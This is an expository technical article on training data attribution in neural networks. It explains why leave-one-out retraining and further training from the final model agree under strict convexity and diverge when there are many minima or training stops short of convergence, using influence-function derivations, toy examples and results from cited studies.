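# Further training and leave-one-out retraining in neural networks: when they agree, and why non-convergence separates them

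## Two ways to measure the effect of one training example

Training data attribution studies how a machine learning model's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from. The simplest question is how the model would differ if one example had been missing from the training data. Two experiments can answer this. In leave-one-out retraining, the experimenter trains the model again from scratch on all the other examples and compares the result with the original. In leave-one-out further training, the experimenter continues training the original model on all the other examples. Further training usually takes much less computation, and it may be the only option for someone who has only downloaded a model. For neural networks, though, the two experiments often give different answers.

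The influence function is a formula that estimates the effect of deleting an observation without refitting the model. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, credit it to the statisticians Hampel (1974) and Cook (1979). Early work used datasets as small as 24 observations. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the formula to deep networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

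### What training does

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. The training data is a set $D$ of $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each of them typically an input paired with the right answer, such as a photograph and its label. A loss function $L(z_i;\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on example $z_i$, and the training loss is the average over all examples:

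$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i;\theta).$$

Training searches for parameters that make this average small. (Some authors sum the losses instead of averaging them, which multiplies everything by $n$ and leaves the best parameters where they were.)

The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla R(\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the training loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. It then repeats this with the gradient at the new parameters. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so in practice each step uses a small random group of examples, called a minibatch. One pass through all the minibatches is an epoch. With 50,000 examples in minibatches of 500, an epoch takes 100 steps. A random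 seed is a number that fixes the computer's random choices, here the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs on identical data with different seeds generally end at different parameters.

A stationary point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient of the training loss is zero, so gradient descent on the full dataset would not change them. How the loss behaves near that point depends on its curvature. For a single parameter, curvature is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. For $p$ parameters, the second derivatives form a $p \times p$ matrix called the Hessian, which describes the curvature in every direction. The curvature is positive in every direction at the bottom of a bowl, but at a saddle it is negative in some directions, and moving in those directions lowers the loss. Koh and Liang's simplest model of handwritten digits had 7,840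 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries.

A toy model with one parameter, $\theta$, illustrates most of this. The model predicts $\theta$ for every example, the data are 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient of the training loss is then $\theta - 6$, which is zero at the mean of the data, and the curvature is 1 everywhere. Gradient descent from 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 moves to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25. Stopping there leaves the model near the stationary point but not at it. The same often happens with real networks. Bae and colleagues note that practitioners stop training to save computation or to avoid overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data). The parameters at which training stops are the final parameters, $\theta^f$, whether or not the gradient is zero there.

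### The two procedures in symbols

Let $A$ be the training algorithm, including its learning rate and number of epochs. It takes a dataset $D$ and initial parameters $\theta^{(0)}$ and returns the final parameters $\theta^f = A(D, \theta^{(0)})$. Let $D_{-i}$ be $D$ without example $z_i$. The experimenter also chooses an output $g(z,\theta)$ to measure. This is usually the loss on a test example $z$, but it can also be the network's score for a particular answer or a total over many test examples.

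Leave-one-out retraining runs the original algorithm from the original starting point on the reduced dataset. It measures

$$g\big(z,\, A(D_{-i}, \theta^{(0)})\big) - g(z, \theta^f).$$

Leave-one-out further training starts from the final parameters and runs a second algorithm $A'$. In its plainest form it measures

$$g\big(z,\, A'(D_{-i}, \theta^f)\big) - g(z, \theta^f).$$

When $g$ is the loss, a positive value means that the model does worse on $z$ without the example, so the example was helping.

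In the toy model, suppose the experimenter drops the value 14, which leaves a mean of 4, and takes $\theta$ itself as the output. Retraining for three steps from 0 gives 2, 3 and 3.5, a change of −1.75 from the original 5.25. Further training for three steps from 5.25 ends at about 4.16, a change of −1.09. Both experiments use the same data, removed example and number of steps, but the change from further training is more than a third smaller.

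In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025) proposed further training as the reference measurement when only the finished model is available. Unlike the plain form above, their version uses a model trained further on the full dataset as the baseline, which matters when $\theta^f$ is not stationary. The second algorithm can also differ from the first. In their main experiments, they cut the learning rate to a tenth and ran for fewer epochs. They say that how long $A'$ should run is an open question. Too short a run may have no measurable effect, while too long a run may produce a model that no longer resembles the one under study.

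Removing an example means reducing its weight in the training loss to zero. Each example has weight $1/n$ in $R(\theta)$, so subtracting $L(z_i;\theta)/n$ removes $z_i$ and leaves the average loss on the remaining examples, up to a constant factor. Subtracting a smaller multiple of $L(z_i;\theta)$ reduces the example's weight without removing it. Influence functions use the parameters' response to a small reduction to extrapolate to full removal.

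The literature does not name the two procedures consistently. Bae and colleagues call retraining from the original initialisation "cold-start" retraining, and they call further training from the final parameters "warm-start" retraining. Koh and Liang reported that influence functions matched "leave-one-out retraining" for a small convolutional image classifier, but they had continued training it from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps. Basu, Pope and Feizi found influence functions fragile in deep learning, and according to Wei and colleagues, they also used further training as the ground truth, for efficiency. So a prominent success and a prominent failure of influence functions in neural networks both concern further training, and neither is direct evidence about retraining from scratch.

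### Cost and access

Retraining requires a full training run for each example of interest. For a dataset of $n$ examples, that means $n$ runs, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) calls computationally prohibitive at scale. Even a small sample can require thousands of runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on attribution for large models, tested retraining on the small language model GPT2-small with 50 removed examples. To average out randomness, it used 50 seeds, and for each seed it trained one model on the full data and 50 models that were each missing one example, for a total of 2,550 runs.

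Further training shortens each run but doesn't reduce the number of runs. Wei and colleagues applied it to a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT, training for one more epoch, which took about 12 minutes per run. With 50 left-out examples and 100 seeds, the total was still around 1,000 GPU-hours. The classifier was first trained for 19 epochs, so repeating that schedule for every run would have taken many times longer. Because both procedures take so long, most people instead compute a score from gradients at the final parameters.

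The other reason to train a finished model further is limited access. Wei and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An analyst with the training algorithm can run it on any subset of the data, and usually works for the organisation that built the model. An analyst without the algorithm may still have checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, along with details such as learning rates, and can use them to trace how each example changed the model. Everyone else has only the final model, including most people who download a network from a platform such as Hugging Face. A developer who has the code but can't afford to run it again is in practice in the same position.

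All three levels assume access to the training dataset. Someone who downloads a model published without its data cannot do leave-one-out retraining, although Wei and colleagues point out that further training on new examples would still be possible.

### Contribution and sensitivity

When the training algorithm is available, the natural question is how much an example contributed to the final model over the whole course of training. The accepted way to find out is to retrain without the example. Someone who has only the final model can't repeat the training, so for this case Wei and colleagues instead measure sensitivity, which is how much the given model changes if training continues without the example. They describe sensitivity as, at best, a localised notion of contribution.

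The two can differ when an example taught the network something early in training and the network now fits that example almost perfectly. The gradient of the example's loss is then close to zero, so leaving it out of the next few epochs changes almost nothing, and the remaining data may not push the network to unlearn what it picked up. Measured sensitivity is therefore near zero, however large the example's contribution was. A reviewer of the work by Wei and colleagues raised this problem, and they list it among their limitations.

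The right quantity depends on the use. Contribution is the right one for finding out whether a model would have had a certain ability without a certain document, and a sensitivity score can replace it only if the two agree. One advantage of sensitivity is that it concerns the particular network people will use, whereas retraining gives information about the training algorithm, which produces a different network on each run.

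### Measures of agreement

To check a cheap score against either procedure, researchers fix a test example, remove several training examples one at a time, and compare the list of measured effects $a$ with the list of predicted effects $b$. Cosine similarity treats the lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

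Pearson correlation is the same quantity computed after subtracting each list's mean from its entries. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the effects. All three range from −1 to 1, and multiplying every prediction by the same positive number changes none of them.

Correlation and cosine similarity differ in how they treat a constant shift. Suppose the measured effects are −1, 0 and 1 and the predictions are 1, 2 and 3. Pearson and Spearman correlation are both exactly 1, but cosine similarity is only 0.38, because every prediction is too high by 2 and the first has the wrong sign. Wei and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly because it is the more demanding test. Adding the same amount to every measured effect, as longer training can do, may therefore lower the cosine similarity, but it leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged.

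The choice of correlation coefficient can change the conclusion. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with cold-start retraining on images of handwritten digits. The Pearson correlation was −0.55 and the Spearman correlation 0.01 for a plain fully connected network, and 0.45 and −0.07 for VGG13, a deeper convolutional network. A few extreme values can greatly change a Pearson correlation while barely affecting the ranks, especially with only 20 removed examples per network, so neither pair of numbers is evidence of real agreement.

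Another test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses groups of examples. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *TRAK* because they found that judging influential examples by eye is subjective and that tests such as finding mislabelled data depend too much on the particular task. To compute the LDS, one draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it, and trains a model from scratch on each. An attribution method gives every training example a score $\tau_i$, and its prediction for subset $S_j$ is the sum of the scores in that subset, $\sum_{z_i \in S_j} \tau_i$. The LDS is the Spearman correlation, across the $m$ subsets, between these sums and the trained models' outputs on a test example, averaged over many test examples. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 trained models were enough for a stable estimate,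 and the same models can be used to compare every method.

Groups also give a clearer signal than single examples. *RL-IF* (2026) studies online reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from data that its own actions generate. The effect of one sample there is tiny compared with the noise of training, so the paper adds an LDS test with 100 subsets of 4,096 samples each.

Adding up scores can miss how examples interact. Suppose the data contains the same example twice. Removing either copy alone changes little, so both scores and their sum are near zero, but removing both copies may change a great deal. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that the LDS assesses additive scores, so a method gets no credit for capturing interactions between examples. A single outlying score can also be enough to spoil the sum, according to *Better Training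 Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025).

The LDS is based on retraining, so a high LDS means that a method predicts what happens when someone trains from scratch on different data. It does not directly measure how well the method predicts the effect of further training. Researchers nonetheless apply retraining tests to methods that have only a finished model to work from. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) computes its scores in the final-model-only setting of Wei and colleagues, then tests them by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) relies mainly on the LDS. Both papers therefore test for contribution, although their methods have access only to the model's sensitivity.

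## When the two procedures agree, and how many minima separate them

In the toy model above, retraining and further training gave different answers after three steps. The difference disappears with more steps because the loss on the four remaining values has one minimum, at their mean of 4, and gradient descent approaches it from both 0 and 5.25. A neural network's loss usually has many minima, so the starting point can still matter after any amount of training.

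### One minimum

A function is strictly convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph everywhere in between. Such a function can have only one minimum, because if two different points shared the lowest value, the graph would dip below that value between them.

If the loss on the reduced dataset $D_{-i}$ is strictly convex and has a minimum, and both procedures run until they reach it, they end at the same parameters whether they start from $\theta^{(0)}$ or $\theta^f$. They therefore give the same removal effect for any output. Wei and colleagues make this argument in an appendix, for classical models such as linear regression, logistic regression and support vector machines. They add that the random order of the examples is a much smaller problem for these models, because stochastic training methods often have convergence guarantees when the objective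 is convex.

The argument requires the loss to be strictly convex both before and after the removal. In linear regression with $p$ parameters, the loss is strictly convex only if $p$ of the inputs are linearly independent, and removing one example can leave only $p-1$. The loss must also have a minimum, which strict convexity doesn't guarantee. For example, $e^{-\theta}$ is strictly convex but keeps decreasing as $\theta$ grows.

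The two procedures must also minimise the same objective, including any penalty on the size of the parameters. With a penalty, subtracting $L(z_i;\theta)/n$ from the full average is no longer equivalent to averaging over the $n-1$ remaining examples, because the two give the penalty slightly different weight relative to the data. The resulting shift in the parameters is of order $1/n$, which matters because the effect of removing one example is usually of order $1/n$ too.

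Experiments on regularised logistic regression fit the theory. Bae and colleagues trained such models to convergence on two small medical datasets and found that every source of disagreement between retraining and the influence function was very small.

### Deriving the influence function

The classical influence function comes from asking how the minimum moves as one example loses weight. Let $\theta(\epsilon)$ minimise the training loss after its weight on $z_i$ falls by $\epsilon$:

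$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) - \epsilon L(z_i;\theta).$$

Assume that the original training reached a minimum exactly, so that $\theta(0) = \theta^f$. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and therefore

$$\nabla R(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon \nabla L(z_i;\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

This equation doesn't give $\theta(\epsilon)$ directly, but the implicit function theorem describes how its solution behaves. Assume that the losses are twice continuously differentiable near $\theta^f$ and that the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 R(\theta^f)$ is invertible. The theorem then guarantees that, for small enough $\epsilon$, there is exactly one solution near $\theta^f$ and that it moves smoothly as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating the equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives

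$$H\,\theta'(0) - \nabla L(z_i;\theta^f) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta'(0) = H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta^f).$$

Full removal means $\epsilon = 1/n$. The last assumption is that the solution moves in nearly a straight line all the way from 0 to $1/n$, and that the output $g$ is nearly linear over that distance. Under that assumption,

$$g(z,\theta(1/n)) - g(z,\theta^f) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla g(z,\theta^f)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^f).$$

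Removing an example lets the parameters move in a direction that raises that example's loss, and they move furthest where the training loss has low curvature.

Authors state the condition on the Hessian in different ways. Zhu and Cangelosi assume a twice differentiable, strictly convex training loss and conclude that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the curvature is positive in every direction. This usually holds, but $\theta^4$ is strictly convex and has zero curvature at its minimum. Bae and colleagues assume strong convexity, which requires the curvature to stay above some positive constant everywhere. Strong convexity guarantees that a minimum exists, that it is unique and that the Hessian there is invertible.

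The toy model meets all the conditions if training runs to the end. The final parameter is then 6, the curvature is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the value 14 is $6 - 14 = -8$. The formula predicts a change of $-8/5 = -1.6$, while the true change is −2. The prediction falls short because removing an example also removes some curvature, which the first-order formula ignores. For a mean, the prediction is too small by a fraction $1/n$ of the true change, which would be 0.1% with 1,000 values.

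The formula does not contain $\theta^{(0)}$. It uses only derivatives at $\theta^f$ and follows the minimum that training happened to reach. Bae and colleagues therefore argue that it is more naturally connected to further training than to retraining. The distinction has no practical consequences as long as there is only one minimum.

### More parameters than examples

Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and many different parameter settings can then fit the data equally well. The same is true of linear regression with fewer examples than parameters, but in that case we can work out exactly where gradient descent ends.

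Take a model that predicts $x \cdot \theta$ for an input $x$, with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient of the training loss is

$$\nabla R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n (x_j\cdot\theta - y_j)\,x_j,$$

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. However long training lasts, it can change the parameters only in directions that these inputs span. In every other direction, the parameters keep their starting values.

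It follows that gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. Let $\theta^\infty$ be the solution it reaches and $\theta'$ any other setting that fits the data. The total movement $\theta^\infty - \theta^{(0)}$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. The difference $\theta' - \theta^\infty$ is at right angles to every input, because both settings make the same predictions on the training data. By Pythagoras, $\theta'$ is further from $\theta^{(0)}$ than $\theta^\infty$ is. Bae and colleagues use this property of quadratic losses to explain why a cold start leads to the solution nearest the initialisation, and a warm start to the one nearest the already trained parameters.

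A made-up example with two parameters and two training points shows how large the difference can be. The first point has input $(1,0)$ and target 1, and the second has input $(1,1)$ and target 3. Only the parameters $(1,2)$ fit both exactly. Suppose training started at $(0,0)$ and ran until it reached them. The output of interest is the prediction at the test input $(0,1)$, which equals the second parameter.

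Removing the second point leaves only the requirement that the first parameter be 1, so every setting of the form $(1, b)$ is a minimum. Further training starts at one of these minima, where the gradient is zero, so the parameters don't change. Retraining starts at $(0,0)$, raises the first parameter to 1 and leaves the second at 0.

| | Final parameters | Prediction at (0,1) | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
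| Original training | (1, 2) | 2 | |
| Further training | (1, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Retraining from (0,0) | (1, 0) | 0 | −2 |

Both runs have converged completely, so more training would not make them agree. The result of retraining also depends on the starting point. From $(0,5)$, the original run would still have ended at $(1,2)$, but retraining without the second point would end at $(1,5)$, so the removal effect would be +3 instead of −2.

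The influence function predicts zero here, in agreement with further training, even though the full problem satisfies the conditions of the implicit function theorem. Training has reached the unique minimum, and the Hessian there is invertible. But the theorem only covers small reductions in weight. As long as the second point keeps any weight, $(1,2)$ remains the only minimum, because it is the only setting that fits both points. When the weight reaches zero, the single minimum becomes a line of minima. The influence function considers only a small reduction, so it does not capture this change.

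### Perfectly fitted examples

The removed point in this example completely determined the second parameter, but further training and the influence function both make it look irrelevant. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves, for a broad class of methods, that the same problem arises whenever a model fits all its training data exactly. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples, for instance because a person has asked a company to delete their data. Retraining without those examples is the ideal, and unlearning methods are meant to require less computation.

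Many of these methods, including ones based on influence functions, update the parameters using loss gradients. They move up the gradient on the examples to forget, down the gradient on the examples to keep, or both, sometimes after multiplying the gradient by a matrix such as an inverse Hessian. Some also add random noise. If the model fits every example exactly and an exact fit minimises the loss, all these gradients are zero. Block and colleagues conclude that such an update then does nothing except add any noise. The original model already minimises the loss on the retained data, so minimising that loss can't be enough to count as forgetting.

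They solve this by defining the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data, with simplicity measured, for example, by the length of the parameter vector. To find it, they use the gradients of the model's predictions, which don't vanish when the loss does. They look for a change in the parameters that makes the model simpler and, to first order, leaves its predictions on the retained examples the same. In the two-point example, preserving the prediction at $(1,0)$ allows changes only in the second parameter. The shortest vector of the form $(1,b)$ is $(1,0)$, which is also where retraining from zero ends. So the finished model and the retained data can be enough to recover the result of retraining, provided one knows which of the many minima retraining would reach. A linear model started at zero reaches the shortest one, but there is no comparably simple rule for a deep network.

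The two procedures disagree only when the minima they reach make different predictions on the test example. In a network with two parameters that predicts $a \cdot b \cdot x$, for example, every pair with $ab = 1$ gives the same predictions on all inputs, so two runs could end at different pairs and still agree on every removal effect.

### Cross-entropy and weight decay

Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy rather than the squared error used in these examples. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a model can classify the whole training set correctly, this loss usually has no minimum.

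To see why, suppose a network has a linear last layer and gives the correct class the highest score on every training example. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 1.1 widens every gap between the correct class's score and its rivals' scores by 10%, which raises the probability of the correct class and lowers every loss. Repeating this step brings the training loss as close to zero as one likes, but no finite setting of the parameters makes it exactly zero.

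The smallest case is a classifier with one parameter, one example, and the loss $\log(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The loss is strictly convex, which is the main condition for the two procedures to agree, but it has no minimum. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent from zero brings $\theta$ to about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and about 13.8 after a million, and $\theta$ keeps growing, so "train until convergence" has no exact meaning. The gradient is never exactly zero, so the first assumption behind the influence function fails, and any comparison between retraining and further training depends on when each run stops.

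Weight decay ensures that a minimum exists. It adds a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss, where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the parameter vector and $\lambda$ is a positive constant, and this penalty grows without limit as the parameters grow. In the one-parameter classifier, the minimum is at about 3.4 for $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 7.2 for $\lambda = 0.0001$. For models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, the penalty also makes the objective strongly convex, so there is exactly one minimum, and both procedures converge to it if they run for long enough.

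How long that takes depends on the size of the penalty. In the two-point example, once the second point is removed, only weight decay acts on the second parameter, and each step multiplies it by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the weight decay that Bae and colleagues chose for their convolutional networks, the parameter takes almost 14,000 steps to halve. At 100 steps per epoch, that is about 139 epochs. Further training for a few epochs would therefore still measure an effect near zero, although the two procedures agree in the limit.

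The same guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, because their loss isn't convex. A small penalty makes the curvature positive only in directions where it was flat or slightly negative before, so several minima can remain, each with its own predictions. More weight decay still seems to help. When Bae and colleagues increased it for a fully connected network trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits, every component of the mismatch between influence functions and retraining shrank, including the difference between cold and warm starts. They suggest that the penalty makes the objective behave more like a strictly convex one.

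### Wide networks tied to their initialisation

Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, but retraining starts from $\theta^{(0)}$, which in a network is normally random. A penalty on the distance from $\theta^{(0)}$ therefore matches retraining more closely. In the two-point example with the start at $(0,5)$, a very weak penalty of this kind would eventually bring the second parameter back to 5, the same value that retraining gives.

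Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, analysed networks with exactly this penalty. They considered networks with one hidden layer, trained only the weights into that layer, and minimised

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^{(0)}\|^2,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's prediction. When the hidden layer is very wide, each weight has to change only a little for the network to fit the data, and the output is then almost a linear function of the weights. Training becomes a form of regularised linear regression, known as kernel ridge regression with the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are by comparing the gradients of the network's output on them.

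This regression has a single minimum and an exact formula for the predictions after removing an example. Zhang and Zhang compared the formula with actual leave-one-out retraining. They trained on 5,000 images each from MNIST (sevens against nines) and CIFAR-10 (cars against planes), for 5,000 epochs so that the loss would converge. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.977 on MNIST and 0.968 on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 hidden units, and 0.996 on both with 80,000. The Spearman correlation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.86 to 0.96.

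So we can predict the result of retraining very accurately without doing it, at least for networks like these. Their theorem supports the experiments only loosely, though, because it requires a width that grows with the eighth power of the number of examples. For 5,000 examples, that power is about $4 \times 10^{29}$. The networks were also unusually simple, with one trainable layer, a squared-error loss and a penalty that few practitioners use.

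The accurate predictions came from the exact regression formula. The ordinary influence function can do much worse, even for the same wide networks. Write $f^{\setminus i}$ for the model trained without example $i$. In the linear regime, the true change in the prediction at a test input $x$ is

$$f^{\setminus i}(x) - f(x) = \alpha_i(x)\,\big(f^{\setminus i}(x_i) - y_i\big),$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ depends on how strongly the test input resembles example $i$ after allowing for the other training inputs. The influence function has the same form, but with the original model's error, $f(x_i) - y_i$, in place of the error of the model that never saw the example. A model that has trained on an example usually fits it much better than one that hasn't. The influence function is then too small by the ratio of the two errors.

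In the two-point example, $\alpha$ is 1 for the removed point. The original model's error on that point is 0, and the retrained model's error is $1 - 3 = -2$. The influence function therefore gives 0, while the true change is −2.

Regularisation narrows the gap between the two errors because it stops the model from fitting its training data exactly. Zhang and Zhang prove that, apart from a small term, the influence function misses at least a fraction

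$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\min} + \lambda}$$

of the true effect, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix of the training inputs. If $\lambda$ is a ninth of $\lambda_{\min}$, for example, at least 90% of the effect is missing. They measured the error for penalties from 1/16 to 16 and found that it followed the bound well. The error was also larger for training points in sparse regions of the data. That makes sense, because a model can still predict a left-out example well if it has seen many similar ones.

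The influence function can miss most of the effect of removing a point even when retraining and further training agree. An example is the two-point problem with an added penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. With the start at zero, the regularised objective has a unique minimum both before and after the removal, so the two procedures agree if they run to convergence. Both give a removal effect of −1.76, while the influence function predicts −0.15.

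Tying further training to the initialisation also requires knowing the initialisation. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model usually doesn't know it, and so can't tell which minimum such a penalty should favour.

### Warm starts in practice

Research on updating models with new data provides independent evidence that the starting point matters for ordinary networks. A company that receives new images every day would like to continue training yesterday's model on the larger dataset instead of starting again. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this by training one model on half of a dataset until convergence and then on all of it, and another on all the data from a random initialisation. They found these accuracies on held-out images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

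| Model and optimiser | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

ResNet-18 is an 18-layer image classifier, and SGD and Adam are two common versions of minibatch gradient descent. The warm start lowered the networks' accuracy by between 1.6 and 4.5 percentage points. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, lost less than one point, which Ash and Adams don't consider significant.

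The gap doesn't come from a failure to fit the training data. In a separate comparison, warm-started and randomly initialised ResNets both reached the maximum training accuracy on the same final dataset but made different predictions on new images, as one would expect from the theory of many minima.

To close the gap, Ash and Adams varied the learning rate and batch size in both rounds of training. Some warm-started models were then as accurate as models trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, so the second round had in effect erased the first. Penalties on the size of the weights improved accuracy but left a gap. Shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little noise before the second round, which they call "shrink and perturb", did close it.

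Later research has mostly treated this gap as a case of loss of plasticity, the declining ability of a network to learn from new data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new data from networks that fit it but generalise badly, and puts warm-started networks in the second group. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the observation that models trained in stages often generalise worse than models trained from scratch. Its remedy is to replace each weight matrix, just before the new data arrives, with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length one.

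The evidence on regularisation has become more mixed. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the half-then-all experiment with 100 epochs in each round. In most of the small models, ordinary weight penalties and penalties on the distance from the initialisation raised the accuracy of warm-started models above that of a model trained from scratch. In VGG-16, a larger convolutional network, they gave no advantage. Such comparisons can mislead if the model trained from scratch is not regularised too. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the accuracy of a warm-started ResNet-18 by 10.9 percentage points and that of one trained from scratch by 10.1 points, so the gap between them hardly changed.

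All these experiments add data, often at least doubling the training set, whereas leave-one-out further training removes one example, which probably does much less damage to accuracy. Ash and Adams found that the gap shrinks as the first round includes more of the data, and in leave-one-out further training the first round includes all of it. They also observed that new examples produced much larger gradients than familiar ones in a warm-started network, and suggested that this imbalance was part of the problem. Leave-one-out further training introduces no new examples. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) similarly finds that loss of plasticity matters less when the data changes gradually, and removing one example changes the data very little.

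The two procedures can disagree on a removal effect even when the loss of accuracy is small. Leaving one image out of 50,000 changes a network's predictions very little, so a difference between two minima that is too small to show up in accuracy can easily be larger than that change. Accuracy is also an average over many test images, so two models with the same accuracy can disagree on the particular image whose prediction someone wants to explain.

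## Non-convergence: how extra training enters the measurement

Most networks are not trained all the way to a minimum of the loss. As a result, retraining and further training give different results even when the loss has only one minimum. If a model was still improving when training stopped, further training usually improves it more, whichever example is left out. Further training without an example therefore mixes the effect of removing the example with the effect of training longer, and the second effect is often far larger.

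### Why training stops early

To avoid overfitting, practitioners often set some examples aside as a validation set and keep the parameters that do best on it. In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) point out that this early stopping can violate the optimality condition behind influence functions. Wei and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose the number of training epochs for their BERT classifier, from a range of 1 to 30. Bae and colleagues trained a small transformer language model for only ten epochs because it started to overfit after a few.

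A longer original run can reduce the problem. Bae and colleagues trained a fully connected network on a tenth of MNIST for between 100 and 9,000 epochs, and the mismatch they attribute to non-convergence shrank with more epochs. Larger models may behave differently. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the length of the full-dataset gradient during training. With the better optimisers, the gradient's length fell on CIFAR-10 and for BERT but hardly fell for GPT-2. On ImageNet it rose, even though the optimisers were still making steady progress. So a falling training loss doesn't mean the model is approaching a stationary point.

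### The extra-training effect

When someone continues training without example $z_i$, the gradient at the first step is

$$\nabla R(\theta^f) - \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_i;\theta^f).$$

If $\theta^f$ is a stationary point, $\nabla R(\theta^f)$ is zero and only the removal moves the parameters. Otherwise the gradient also pushes them towards a better fit to the whole dataset. This push is the same whichever example is removed and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, whereas the push from the removal is of order $1/n$. The extra-training effect is the change in the output from continuing to train on the full dataset.

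A larger version of the toy model, with the same loss but 100 made-up targets, shows the sizes involved. The targets have a mean of 10, and one of them is 20. Training starts at 0 with a very small learning rate and stops at 8, 80% of the way to the minimum at 10. Further training without the target of 20 then covers half the remaining distance.

The other 99 targets have a mean of about 9.90, so $\theta$ rises from 8 to about 8.95, a change of +0.95. Removing a high target should lower $\theta$, so this change has the wrong sign. The same amount of further training on all 100 targets raises $\theta$ from 8 to 9, so the extra-training effect is +1. Subtracting it leaves −0.05. Retraining from 0 without the target, for as many steps as the original run, again covers 80% of the distance and ends at 7.92, a change of −0.08. If both runs had converged, the change would have been −0.10.

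The table adds two more removals, on the assumption that the data also include a target of 10 and a target of 0.

| Removed target | Further training, raw | Further training, adjusted | Retraining, same length | Retraining, both runs converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.95 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 10 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | +1.05 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.10 |

If there were 10,000 targets with the same mean, instead of 100, the extra-training effect would still be +1, but the adjusted difference for the target of 20 would shrink to −0.0005. The raw change would be almost the same for every example.

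Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier that separates two groups of points in a plane. When they remove one point in a corner, the influence function shifts the boundary between the groups only near that point. Continuing to train on the remaining points redraws the whole boundary, because the model is still learning to fit them. They regard the effect of longer training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are, to that extent, more useful than the measured effect of removing a point, which influence functions fail to match.

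Extra training can affect retraining too, if the new run is longer than the original. In the experiments of Bae and colleagues, further training lasted half as many epochs as the original run. They trained the cold-start models for as many epochs as the original run and further training combined, or 1.5 times the original length. In the example with 100 targets, retraining without the target of 20 for 1.5 times the original length ends at 9.01, a change of +1.01 from the original model's 8. Retraining for the original length gives a change of −0.08. A fair baseline for a longer retraining run is a model trained for equally long on the full dataset.

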